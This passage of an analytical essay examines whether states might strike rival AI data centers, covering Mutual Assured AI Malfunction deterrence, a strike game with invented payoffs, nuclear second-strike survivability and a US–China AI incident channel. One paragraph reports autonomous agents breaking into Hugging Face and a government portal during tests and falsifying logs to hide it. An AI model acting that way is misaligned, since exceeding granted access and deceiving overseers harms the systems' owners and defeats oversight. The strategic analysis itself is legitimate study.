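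If RAND is right, an American monopoly would put Chinese sites at greater risk. Epoch AI's data suggest that those sites are much smaller, so the largest campuses are not necessarily the most likely targets. A state with less compute may be easier to set back by destroying a few sites, though the effect would also depend on its remaining sites and foreign suppliers.

RAND's findings also create a problem for people who advise governments because, as Clark observes, teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. He writes that most people would say leaders should be told anyway, but he does not find that reply conclusive. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, thinks states are most likely to miscalculate during a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more transparent race might give them a shared understanding of the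 risks. Transparency would help if it corrected exaggerated fears, but it could raise q if it revealed that a rival really was about to gain a decisive lead.

Katzke and Futerman use the same beliefs to argue against racing at all. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if American leaders understand it, Chinese and Russian leaders can too, and they would then see an American project as a threat to their survival. The race would be safer if they didn't understand it, but the case for racing assumes that governments do. Secrecy would also help, but Katzke and Futerman think the project would be too large to hide. Rivals might hold back from attacking if they expected to win the race themselves, but then the United States could not be sure of winning.

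An attacker would also have to consider the American response. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the attacker might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons and hope to keep the war limited. They regard full nuclear retaliation as about as great a threat to the attacker as American superintelligence. If each counts as a harm of 100, then C = 10 represents a 10% chance of full retaliation and no other harm from striking. With s = 0.8 and r = 0.3, the strike is no longer worthwhile once that chance reaches 24%, even for a government that is certain the harm from American superintelligence will come. The temptation to strike is strongest if a limited attack could wipe out the American lead, as Katzke and Futerman suppose an adversary might believe, but the attack in this example removes less than a third of the danger.

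Their conclusion and RAND's can be reconciled. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if superintelligence offered decisive advantages and governments knew it, but they do not argue that either condition holds. RAND's low estimate allows for leaders believing otherwise, or for AI proving less decisive. A reader could accept both and conclude that preventive war is unlikely now but would become much more likely if the advocates of racing persuaded everyone that superintelligence would be decisive.

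Katzke and Futerman think governments could avoid the danger by agreeing not to build superintelligence. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. A study publicized by RAND found that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma over AGI, although they might also decide that the risks of speed outweigh the benefits of being first. Which dilemma they face depends on whether each government would rather win the race or avoid it.

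Even in a trust dilemma, each side must be able to check that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is unusually hard to regulate by treaty because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated. Today's campuses support Vaynman and Volpe's view because the same sites train frontier models and serve commercial customers. An inspector could not tell from the buildings alone whether a state was keeping its promise. A dedicated government project might be easier to identify if its owners kept it apart from commercial work.

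### Whether a rising state can bind itself

A state that expects to pull ahead could try to reassure its rivals before they attack. Patell and Guest examine this strategy, which they call restraint, by asking how the United States might convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the power to do so. Restraint lowers q in the strike condition, and it can prevent an attack without lowering q to zero. In the example above, an adversary whose q started at 0.6 would hold back once q fell below about 0.42.

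Promises alone are weak evidence, because an aggressive government would make them too. A costly signal is meant to make a promise more believable by requiring the government to give something up or risk losing it. For example, a government can "tie its hands" by making a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government keeps such a pledge only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. If domination is worth 100 to it and the reputation it would lose is worth 20, it breaks the pledge.

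Spending money up front does even less, because the money is gone whatever the government does later and so does not affect that later choice. It also does not reveal which governments are restrained. An aggressive government gains more from avoiding a preventive war, because it wants to reach the point where it can dominate, so it will pay at least as much as a restrained one. Patell and Guest find the same weakness in costs that a government pays in installments regardless of its behavior.

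A more promising approach is for a government to make an investment now that it can recover only by keeping its word. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. Schelling compared exposed cities to hostages, and the chips would work similarly. Their vulnerability would make an American promise more believable, whereas vulnerable chips at home may tempt a rival to attack.

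Under this form of escrow, the United States might use its new military power to take the chips back, although a host that acted quickly could destroy them first. A stake large enough to restrain an aggressive government might also be too large for any government to accept. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to anything of this kind today.

They identify two deeper problems. The first, the "power shift" problem, is that a signal has to influence a future United States that is far stronger than the present one. If AI made the country vastly richer, it could easily absorb a forfeit that looks enormous now, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish it. American voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited them. The settlement between A and B failed for the same reason, since A's promise was worth little once A had become strong.

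The "type shift" problem is that intentions can also change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want more once domination becomes possible. Suppose a restrained government has a probability *p* of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage. If an adversary would lose *V* by being dominated and *c* by fighting a preventive war, it will hold back only if *p* is no greater than *c* / *V*. With *c* at 10 and *V* at 100, the limit is 10%. If each presidential election had a 5% chance of producing an aggressive government, the cumulative risk would pass that limit at the third election.

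The limit is so low because Patell and Guest's model assumes that a preventive war always stops the rival from gaining its advantage, which means s and r both equal 1 in the strike condition. If an attack has an 80% chance of success and removes 30% of the danger, the limit rises from 10% to about 42%. An adversary with poor options for attack can therefore tolerate much more doubt about American intentions.

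The United States could also try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack certain military capabilities, or that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty even when officials ask them to. Such a guarantee would hold even if a later government wanted to dominate other countries. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that did refuse might still help build a successor that didn't, or produce research that others could turn into weapons.

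An adversary would have to verify these measures. It would need confidence in the systems it knew about and would have to rule out secret ones, which might require monitoring much of the compute in the United States. Even sincere measures could alarm it. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead it to think that the Pentagon expected to have such weapons soon.

These obstacles are most serious for an adversary that is sure the United States will gain lasting dominance and would abuse it. Katzke and Futerman's argument starts from the first belief. A less certain adversary would need less reassurance and might not need a permanent promise. Patell and Guest note that a rival may expect to catch up in AI or gain some other advantage. If it expected to catch up in eight years, a ten-year commitment could be enough.

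## When two AI projects can disable each other

Schelling's householder gains by shooting first because a dead burglar cannot shoot back, and a country gains the same advantage when its missiles destroy an enemy's missiles. Destroying compute does not prevent retaliation, because a country that loses its largest data center campus still has its submarines, bombers and armies, and can use them against the attacker the same day.

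RAND's index of first-strike stability shows the difference. If A destroys all of B's campuses but none of its 100 bombers, B can still do 100 units of damage, the same as if B had attacked first. Both ratios therefore stay at 1, and so does the index.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives practical reasons why AGI would not remove the protection that nuclear weapons provide. A country could still hide its nuclear forces with decoys and random movement, disconnect them from networks, or deliver bombs by other routes. An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike in the real world, so it could never be confident that the strike would work. If Fearon is right, even a country that has lost both its compute and the AI race remains dangerous to attack.

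Retaliation is less certain after a small or deniable attack. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, thinks that sabotage below some threshold would carry little risk of a nuclear response, and that neither side knows in advance where that threshold is. A missile barrage on Indiana would be well above it, but corrupted software in a cooling system might not be.

### Where a reason to strike first remains

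The incentive to strike first is clearest for compute that helps to fight a war, since destroying it in the first hour weakens every attack the other side makes afterward. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI sector to weaken its forces or economy, even if AI had not caused the war. Vogt and Kollars suggest in a Modern War Institute article that China might restrict data flows from Johor, Malaysia, to Singapore, which gives the American military logistical support.

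However, armed forces can run a finished model at many smaller sites, so destroying one campus hurts them only if they lack spare capacity elsewhere. Little is public about which military tasks depend on which sites. This uncertainty also matters legally. Mueller points out that preemptive war may be lawful but preventive war usually is not, so a government that wanted to stop a rival's training run would have good reason to call the campus a military facility.

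Compute used for cyber operations raises a similar problem. The same AI system can find flaws in an enemy's software and help repair flaws in its owner's. A country whose cyber defense depended on a few sites could lose that defense at the start of a war. Fearon thinks a country's conventional forces could become much stronger, at least briefly, if it could find every enemy intrusion while disabling the enemy's command and surveillance systems. He does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, he thinks the effect might slightly favor peace, because neither could trust its own systems to carry out a complicated attack.

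In the third case, two projects are close to building a system that both governments consider decisive, and each government can stop the other's project. Whichever government strikes first can keep working while its rival rebuilds. The attacker still faces retaliation, but it avoids falling behind.

It is doubtful that the United States and China could disable each other's AI projects for long. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by the RAND researcher Mueller, argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mueller also thinks that crippling the American AI industry would take far more than a few small attacks. Interrupting a single training run would be much easier, though, so it is more plausible that each country could disable the other's projects for a few months than for several years.

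### A game with two rival projects

Suppose A and B each have one vulnerable AI project. Each decides whether to wait or strike without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| A strikes | −2, −10 | −6, −6 |

A project that strikes alone loses 2, from the operation and its consequences. The victim loses 10, because its project stops while its rival's continues. If both strike, each loses only 6, because neither pulls ahead.

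Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B striking. Waiting is worth −10*p* to A, and striking is worth −2(1 − *p*) − 6*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, and striking is better above that. At a *p* of 0.2, waiting is worth −2 and striking −2.8, so A waits. At 0.5, waiting is worth −5 and striking −4, so A strikes, even though its best outcome is for neither side to strike. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets *p* at 0.5, would strike.

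Now suppose that much of each side's compute would survive an attack. The victim of a one-sided attack loses 5 instead of 10, and each side loses 4.5 if both strike. Waiting is worth −5*p* and striking is worth −2(1 − *p*) − 4.5*p*, so the threshold rises to 0.8. A government would then do better by striking first only if it believed the chance of being attacked was above 80 percent.

The threshold depends on how much a project loses by striking alone and how much more it loses as the only victim than when both projects strike.

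threshold = cost of striking alone ÷ (cost of striking alone + gap)

Survivable compute raises the threshold by shrinking the gap from 4 to 0.5, because a victim that can keep working does not fall far behind. Reducing the damage does not raise the threshold if the gap stays the same. For example, cheaper repairs might reduce the victim's loss to 8 and the loss when both strike to 4, but the threshold would still be 1/3.

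| Situation | Strikes alone | Only victim | Both strike | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable compute | −2 | −10 | −6 | 0.33 |
| Survivable compute | −2 | −5 | −4.5 | 0.80 |
| Cheaper repairs | −2 | −8 | −4 | 0.33 |
| Having the only working project is worth 1 | −1 | −10 | −6 | 0.20 |
| Any strike starts a war costing each side 18 more | −20 | −28 | −24 | 0.83 |

The last row shows why it matters that armies and nuclear weapons would survive an attack on compute. If any such attack would start a destructive war, governments have strong reason to wait even when their campuses are completely exposed. The temptation to strike first is greatest when both sides expect the fighting to stay confined to AI projects.

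*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. It presents resilience as a way to avoid disaster on the path to AGI, whatever course that path takes, and does not claim that resilience would win the race. The game supports resilience that keeps the victim of an attack in the race, provided that both governments fear attack more than they want to win.

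### What the game leaves out

The basic game assumes that a government that strikes alone gains nothing from being ahead. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an enormous prize for reaching superintelligence could itself provoke preemptive attacks. Adding a prize of 1 to the game for having the only working project lowers the threshold to 0.2. With a prize above 2, striking is better even if the rival is certain to wait. The choice then no longer depends on fear of the rival striking and reduces to the strike condition, with the prize in place of s × r × q × D and 2 in place of C.

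A prize that large turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from such a game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding decisive weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes made the rivalry less stable. Cooperation could become possible once Root included dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue the wrong goals. These results follow from the payoffs he chose, so we cannot infer from them which game the two governments think they are playing.

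China may not want to play either game. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to make better use of the technology. If China had that plan, it would rather steal from American AI campuses than destroy them.

The stakes may also be unequal. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own project to destroy a more valuable one. If China's project were much smaller than America's, an exchange that destroyed both might leave China relatively better off, so an American threat to retaliate only against Chinese data centers would be a weak deterrent.

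The game also fixes *p* in advance and gives each side a single move. Real governments can gather intelligence, warn each other, attack a few machines or wait a week, and what they do changes the other side's estimate of *p*. A third country could attack one side and let it blame the other. The payoffs are invented, so the thresholds illustrate how the incentives work and do not estimate when any real government would strike first.

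### Pressure on the owner

A missile crew that expects to lose its missiles can fire them. The owner of a data center campus cannot do that with its chips, but it can try to get more computing out of them before an attack.

The most obvious step is to hurry a training run by skipping tests or postponing security work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a threat of attack would probably not slow AI development, because a side that reached superintelligence in time could prevent the attack. Fearon's chapter gives a reason to doubt that it could, since people nearly always need time to engineer a new weapon, manufacture it and learn to operate it. A model would not be shooting down missiles the day after it finished training, but leaders who thought it might would still hurry.

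Copying the weights to other sites is a more reassuring response. It lowers *r* in the strike condition because an attack can no longer destroy the model, and it doesn't directly threaten anyone. However, each copy gives thieves another place to break in, and a half-trained copy is of little use without another large cluster.

An owner might also deploy a model early, for example by using it in cyber operations before engineers have tested it properly. The owner may prefer using an imperfect model to waiting and having its campus destroyed. A rival that saw the deployment might conclude that the danger had arrived sooner than it expected.

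Fear of a fast attack could also lead the owner to automate its defenses. Software that disconnects a user by mistake does limited harm, but software that counterattacks by mistake could start a conflict. Automating counterattacks would also involve the same trade-off between speed and error that Schelling's radar operators faced. Mueller mentions automatic retaliation as the extreme way to make a threat credible, and compares it to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "doomsday machine".

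In November 2026, President Trump and President Xi reportedly agreed to limit such delegation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. An automated response to a cyberattack might not count as a major operation, so the agreement may not cover the decisions governments have the strongest reason to automate.

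The case for these pressures rests mostly on argument. There is no well-known case of a developer rushing a training run or releasing a model because it feared a military attack. Such a case would be hard to identify because, as Miles Brundage writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, commercial competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. The best evidence concerns copying. Most of Amazon's customers in Bahrain moved their work elsewhere after the first Gulf strikes, but they were moving ordinary business systems during a war that had already begun.

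### Outages and intruders

A large training run can fail because of a faulty cable, a software bug or a power cut, and a spy could cause the same failure. Fearon writes that when a military system malfunctions, its owner may not know whether an enemy has exploited the system or the fault is internal. The owner of a computing campus faces the same uncertainty, and is more likely to suspect sabotage if it thinks a rival has good reason to attack.

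Suppose engineers normally attribute 2% of serious failures to sabotage. A run then fails just before completion, and they judge that such timing is ten times as likely with sabotage as without it. The probability of sabotage rises to about 17%. If the same failure happens in a crisis, when they already attribute 10% of serious failures to sabotage, the probability rises to about 53%.

A government that treated sabotage as the start of a wider attack might use that probability as its *p*. It would wait in the calm year. In the crisis, when *p* is 53%, it would strike if its compute were vulnerable, because the threshold for striking is then 1/3, but wait if its compute were survivable, because the threshold is then 80%. Officials with survivable compute can therefore overestimate *p* by more without striking first.

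A run of outages in the United States in November 2026 shows how easily people suspect an attack. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists disruptions at the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Marriott, Apple and the National Security Agency within five days. The aviation agency grounded every flight in the country after work on its cables flooded an older system with data. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and the National Security Agency blamed routine maintenance. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports that some people nevertheless bought generators and emergency supplies.

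Officials were calmer. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said with "98% certainty" that there was no cyberattack, because intelligence agencies saw no suspicious traffic and nobody had claimed responsibility. He also repeated an unnamed technology expert's theory that AI had caused the failures. The episode is mildly reassuring, since the government did not mistake ordinary faults for an attack. But Trump was preparing for a friendly summit with Xi at the time, and six failures in five days would have been much harder to dismiss during a blockade of Taiwan.

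A government can correctly detect an intrusion and still be wrong about who ordered it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. No government ordered either intrusion.

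Skill and concealment used to be fair signs that a state was responsible, but these incidents make them less reliable. If a Chinese ministry found an American company's agent altering its logs, the ministry might reasonably think American intelligence had sent the agent. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame an agent that escaped from a test.

One such mistake is unlikely to start a war by itself. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, because leaders normally decide to fight. A false alarm would probably do its damage by changing what leaders believed before they decided.

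### The US–China incident channel

A direct line between governments could help them correct such mistakes. American and Chinese officials discussed one for AI as early as 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and wanted to discuss export controls. Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a direct line revived in spring 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model, alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

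Trump and Xi agreed to establish the channel at their September summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the White House and China's State Council, although the Americans called the subject "super intelligence". The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what information the two sides would share, as the Greek site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

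There has been little visible progress since then. The United States was still planning to propose a notification system a week after the summit, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). On November 10, Bessent again said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. It remains unclear whether anyone can use the channel yet.

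Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, said both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought an AI agent's unauthorized access to the other country's systems was a likely trigger for notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Chan's threshold would exclude a quiet intrusion into a computing campus, which may be the incident most likely to look like preparation for an attack.

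The channel would be most useful for admitting an accident. If the United States told China that a company's agent had entered a Chinese network, and supplied the addresses the agent was using and a way to shut it out, Chinese engineers could check the information. Saboteurs would have little reason to give their victim such help. But the company would have to discover the escape quickly, and the US government would have to admit it before China drew its own conclusions.

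A failed training run is harder to discuss. The victim would have to reveal that an important project was in trouble, and a denial from the other government would prove little, because a guilty government would deny it too. Officials might still gain time by talking, and in a crisis a day's delay could be enough for engineers to find an accidental cause, such as a broken cable.

### Promises not to attack

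India and Pakistan offer a model for another remedy. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, or to help anyone else do so. The agreement took effect in 1991, and since 1992 the two governments have exchanged lists of the protected sites, with their coordinates, every January. They have kept doing so through several military crises. The agreement does not provide for inspections, so each side relies on the other's list.

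Neither country has openly attacked a site on the other's list, but the agreement may not be the reason. Both have nuclear weapons, and bombing a reactor could spread radiation across a shared border. Still, the annual exchange of lists shows that bitter rivals can keep a narrow promise while disagreeing about almost everything else.

In the game, a similar promise about computing campuses would make striking first less attractive. If breaking it lowered an unprovoked attacker's payoff by 1 through lost reputation, the threshold would rise from 0.33 to 0.43. The promise might help more by lowering *p*, if each government believed that the other would keep its word.

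Such an agreement would be harder to apply to compute than to reactors. Bombing a campus does not release radiation, so an attacker has less reason to hold back. Campuses also grow and change users within months, so a yearly list would soon be out of date. Military use is the biggest problem. Neither government is likely to promise to spare a data center used to direct attacks on its troops, but if the agreement excluded military sites, each could claim that any campus it wanted to hit was military. If the agreement protected every listed campus, armed forces would have a reason to move their systems to those campuses.

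The promise would also have to hold when one side thought it was about to lose the race for good, which is when the commitment problem is worst. It may therefore reduce the fear of a surprise attack more than it reduces the motive to strike preventively.

Some strategists would not want a non-attack agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with sabotage. An effective non-attack agreement would remove the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends.

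## Deterrence through mutual vulnerability of AI projects

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the vulnerability of AI projects would discourage states from racing for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* presented the idea along with plans to limit the spread of advanced chips and dangerous AI and to keep American AI competitive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

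MAIM includes a prediction that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to give its owner lasting dominance. It also includes advice that governments organize this threat and keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, because a disorganized version would be more dangerous. A reader can accept the prediction and reject the advice. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney mainly examine the prediction, which they doubt.

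### The argument for MAIM

If only one state had superintelligence, it might design weapons its rivals could not counter. Hendrycks and colleagues compare its position to that of the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the state lost control of the system, everyone else would be in danger too, so rivals have reason for alarm in either case. The argument also depends on rivals recognizing the danger in time and being able to disable the project. If all of this is true and every government knows it, no government should begin a project that others will disable.

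Most disputes about MAIM concern the danger (q × D), the effectiveness of sabotage (s × r) or the cost (C) in the strike condition. MAIM adds a second decision, because the racing state can anticipate that its rivals would strike and can stop before they do.

The main danger in the paper is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from research in which AI only assists. They fear that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. It would also reduce human supervision to its lowest level just when mistakes would be most serious.

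They think states can already disable such a project. Frontier developers have lax security and need data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The proposed responses form an escalation ladder:

- espionage
- covert sabotage
- overt cyberattacks
- physical attacks on AI infrastructure
- broader hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI

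Starting with limited measures gives the racing state a chance to back down and suits a saboteur that does not know how much force it will need. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance what would lead them to escalate, and eventually to verify restraint by tracking chips and inspecting data centers.

### Denial and retaliation

A state can deter an aggressor by punishment, threatening enough harm to leave it worse off even if it gets what it wants, or by denial, threatening to make the attempt fail. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies mainly on denial, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on punishment because a country that destroyed its enemy's cities would then lose its own.

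| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| Threat | Devastation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| What has to survive | Retaliatory forces | The means of sabotage |
| What has to stay exposed | Cities | AI projects |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. An attack crosses a clear line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's weapons will very likely survive and very likely reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find each feature missing or doubtful in MAIM.

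Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics hold MAIM to the wrong standard. MAIM does not require retaliation, they argue, because a state can disable a rival's project before it is complete instead of absorbing an attack and hitting back. It does not require attribution either, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. They liken MAIM to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

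The answer deals with the fourth feature on the list, but a denial threat still needs a recognizable trigger, a response that works and a rival that understands the threat. Attribution also matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. They want states to use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder to warn a racing state that it has gone too far. An unexplained failure in a training run cannot serve as that warning, because the victim may blame a faulty cable or the wrong country.

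The proposal's language has also shifted. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed in TIME, says the United States must make clear that destabilizing AI projects "will provoke retaliation". This may mean only that sabotage would follow a bid for dominance. But the top rung of the ladder includes attacks unrelated to AI, which are punishment by any definition.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND raises a deeper objection to the nuclear comparison, which is that MAIM inverts Cold War deterrence. Peace between the superpowers rested on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM requires each side to keep one ready.

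### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A country cannot safely dominate a rival that could still destroy its cities. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage only if it caused a jump in military capability and the new capability undermined the threat of nuclear retaliation. Rivals could keep pace with a gradual improvement. Hendrycks largely agrees, conceding in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his post announcing the paper, that dominance probably requires overcoming nuclear deterrence and that this would be hard.

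Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will enable a country to defeat an enemy's second strike. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they describe three ways to do so. An attacker could destroy every enemy weapon at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever was left.

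Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might find them by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of faint wakes. Winter-Levy thinks this would take an enormous number of sensors, some of them in waters the enemy controls, and that navies would respond with jamming and decoys. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to destroy every submarine. If a navy had ten at sea and an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each, there would be a 40% chance that at least one survived.

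Rodriguez (2026), the host of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, similarly notes that even a first strike that destroyed 95% of a country's arsenal would leave the attacker facing unacceptable damage. A country that began with 600 warheads would still have 30. Lalwani also asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

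These doubts assume that the other side has time to respond. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines during parts of the 1960s through the 1980s, when the submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters near Iceland. AI could create similar periods of vulnerability. Lalwani accepts that very fast progress could change the calculation.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* focuses on that possibility. It predicts that a government with self-improving AI would use it for military research and might jump years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. But the lead would be decisive only if it could overcome the strongest nuclear deterrent those rivals could build. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the main barriers to a disarming strike are costs, which a large AI lead could lower. For example, if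 AI made underwater drones very cheap, Winter-Levy's objection about the number of sensors would be weaker.

Both camps focus on whether a country could still retaliate after a first strike. They disagree mainly about how large a lead one country could gain and how long its rivals would have to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case for any lead of a year or two, because new weapons need testing and manufacture, and the attacker would get only one attempt. Nobody has good evidence about what would happen if the lead were equivalent to several decades of research.

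Other critics doubt that such a lead will appear. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers a chance to impose control. Wildeford and Delaney note that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal a leading model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn even a short delay into a large difference in capability. A comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article describes theft as a mild form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Theft would help less if the thief lacked the compute to use the stolen model.

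Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on governments believing that superintelligence might let a rival escape nuclear deterrence, whether or not it could. They would also have to sabotage the rival's project before superintelligence existed, while the rival's nuclear weapons still worked. They would therefore face the full risk of nuclear war to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

### Thresholds and foresight

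A government that threatens sabotage has to decide what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. David Abecassis tests this proposal against seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He writes that the threshold must be impossible to avoid on the way to the forbidden act, and that the deterring state must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. The deterring state must also have both the ability and the will to respond. The response must harm the racing state more than the forbidden act would benefit it, and the racing state must care about both the harm and the benefit.

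Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest problem is the threshold for an attack. AI speeds up AI research gradually, so a developer can approach a recursion in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model can do, and they can add abilities after training. By the time a recursion is under way, there may be little time left to stop it.

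Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Delaney gives a NATO example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do for a NATO member to shoot it down, but Russia would probably send more drones if it were sure that no member would shoot at them.

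These examples show that vague threats can work against acts that everyone recognizes as hostile, such as sending a drone across a border or attacking a power grid. A training run is ordinary business, so rivals would have to persuade each other that it becomes a threat at some size or degree of automation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That might happen, but until it does, MAIM's threshold is less clear than those in their examples because rivals don't agree that the act itself is hostile.

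The scheme is also partly circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that threatening sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis points out that the threat depends on detecting a violation, which may be impossible without the inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as a rival's ordinary data centers, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

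Even a clear threshold would not help if governments failed to grasp its importance. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would be confident enough in forecasts about superintelligence to risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. These points make it likely that a government would have the information and means to act, but they are weaker evidence that a president or party secretary would use them. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese officials see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models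 will lead to superintelligence.

### Whether sabotage would work, and who would dare

Sabotage can delay an AI project more easily than it can end one. Developers who discover interference with a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the weights. They may be able to shut down equipment before an attack on their hardware spreads. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and kept going at a slower pace, and no form of attack stopped AI development. He admits that this is a limited sample.

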